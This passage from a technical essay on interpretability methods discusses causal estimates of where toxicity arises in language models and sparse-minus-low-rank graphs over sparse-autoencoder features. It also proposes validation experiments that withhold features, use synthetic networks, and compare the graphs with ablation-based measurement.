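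They grouped prompts into three topics and estimated how much of the prompts' effect on toxicity passes through each block. To adjust for topic, they reweighted the examples so that prompts and topics were no longer correlated. After the adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly over the blocks, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localised.

The result is suggestive at best, and Fotouhi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. Toxicity rates differed little between topics, ranging from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini. They also derived the topics from the same numerical prompt summaries whose effects they were measuring.

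A deeper problem is that Fotouhi and colleagues' estimator needs every prompt to be possible at every combination of topic and activation, but in a network the prompt determines the activations exactly. They reduced prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each to lessen the problem, but did not remove it. They leave the obvious check, disabling the blocks they identified, to future work.

*CausalDetox* (2026) uses observational data to estimate a lower bound on the probability that an attention head is both necessary and sufficient for toxic output. It selects heads by this score, then intervenes on them by steering or fine-tuning. A sparse-minus-low-rank graph could also be used to choose targets for intervention.

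### Withholding features on purpose

Nobody knows the true hidden variables of a language model, but a researcher can create some by deleting recorded features. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Fit the full model to, say, 1,010 features, including ten broad ones. Leave the broad features' edges unpenalised, since they would otherwise act as hubs and distort the reference graph.
2. Delete the ten broad features and refit, choosing the penalties by the same rule.
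3. Compare the edges among the remaining 1,000 features in the two fits.
4. Repeat with a graphical lasso for comparison.

The first fit also predicts the new low-rank part. Write $k$ for the kept features and $w$ for the withheld ones. If the first fit gives $K=S-L$, then deleting the withheld features should leave $S_{kk}$ unchanged and replace $L_{kk}$ with

$$L'=L_{kk}+K_{kw}K_{ww}^{-1}K_{wk}.$$

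The rank should rise by at most ten. The researcher can compare the estimated low-rank part directly with $L'$ and compute from $L'$ how evenly the deleted features' effects are spread. The second calculation checks the incoherence condition on something close to the true matrix, which is rarely possible.

Some edges will change because of sampling noise alone. Refitting all 1,010 features on different documents shows how many, and the deletion should not change many more edges than that. The four-feature example passes this test without noise.

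Deleting other kinds of features would show where the method fails. In theory, deleting a feature with edges to only two or three others should create new edges among those neighbours. Deleting randomly chosen features should give results in between. These tests could usefully follow the second set of simulations by Frot and colleagues, who varied the number of hidden variables from 5 to 30 and the share of recorded variables each one affects from 15% to 70%, then sorted the 500 data sets into four groups by incoherence. Their method found undirected edges better than the competing methods even in the least favourable group.

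Passing this test would show that the method gives consistent answers when known features are removed, but not that the reference graph was right, since both fits could share the same mistakes. SAE features may also be easier for the low-rank term to absorb than the influences that are actually missing.

One could test the method on a small artificial network where the correct edges are known. The network could have a layer of 900 output features in 300 groups of three, with a separate source for each group and five more sources that affect all 900 features. With independent noise on each output, the correct $S$ has 900 edges, three in each group, and $L$ has rank five. Letting the groups overlap would then show how often common effects produce false edges, and passing the outputs through a threshold would show how much sparse firing affects the results.

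### Whether to fit a statistical graph at all

If interventions are more informative, a researcher could skip the graph and measure every connection by intervention. The computation required is not a strong objection for effects between layers. Ablating one feature shows its effect on every later feature at once, so testing 1,000 features on 256 tokens each takes 256,000 ablations, the same as the number of tokens in the earlier covariance example. The amount of computation is also of a similar order if the researcher saves the results for preceding tokens and measures only later features at the same token. For a feed-forward block, Jacobians take even less computation.

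Direct measurements also give the direction of each effect and aren't confounded by topic in the same way. Topic still influences which tokens enter the sample, so an average effect may not hold for other text. Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions can be expensive when people have to label the outputs.

Screening is easier to justify when a researcher wants to know whether two features work together. The researcher ablates the features separately and jointly, then checks whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones. For 1,000 features, testing all 499,500 pairs on 256 tokens takes about 128 million joint ablations, while testing only 3,000 edges takes 768,000.

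A graph used to screen feature pairs for later tests needs high recall, because those tests cannot recover a pair it has dropped. Its false positives only waste some computation. The edge penalty should therefore be lower than for a graph used as a final result. Rare features need a separate search.

It would take researchers fairly little work to test whether $L$ improves the screen. They could run the same interventions on 3,000 edges from $S$, the 3,000 strongest edges from a graphical lasso, the 3,000 most correlated pairs and 3,000 random pairs. If the edges from $S$ pass no more often than the most correlated pairs, there is little reason to fit the larger model for this purpose.

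Statistical graphs are still more relevant than interventions for grouping the fragments of a split concept, such as the features for days of the week, which may not affect one another at all. $S$ describes which features actually vary together after allowing for broad influences, while an ablation measures the effect of changing a feature, even if that change rarely occurs in real text.
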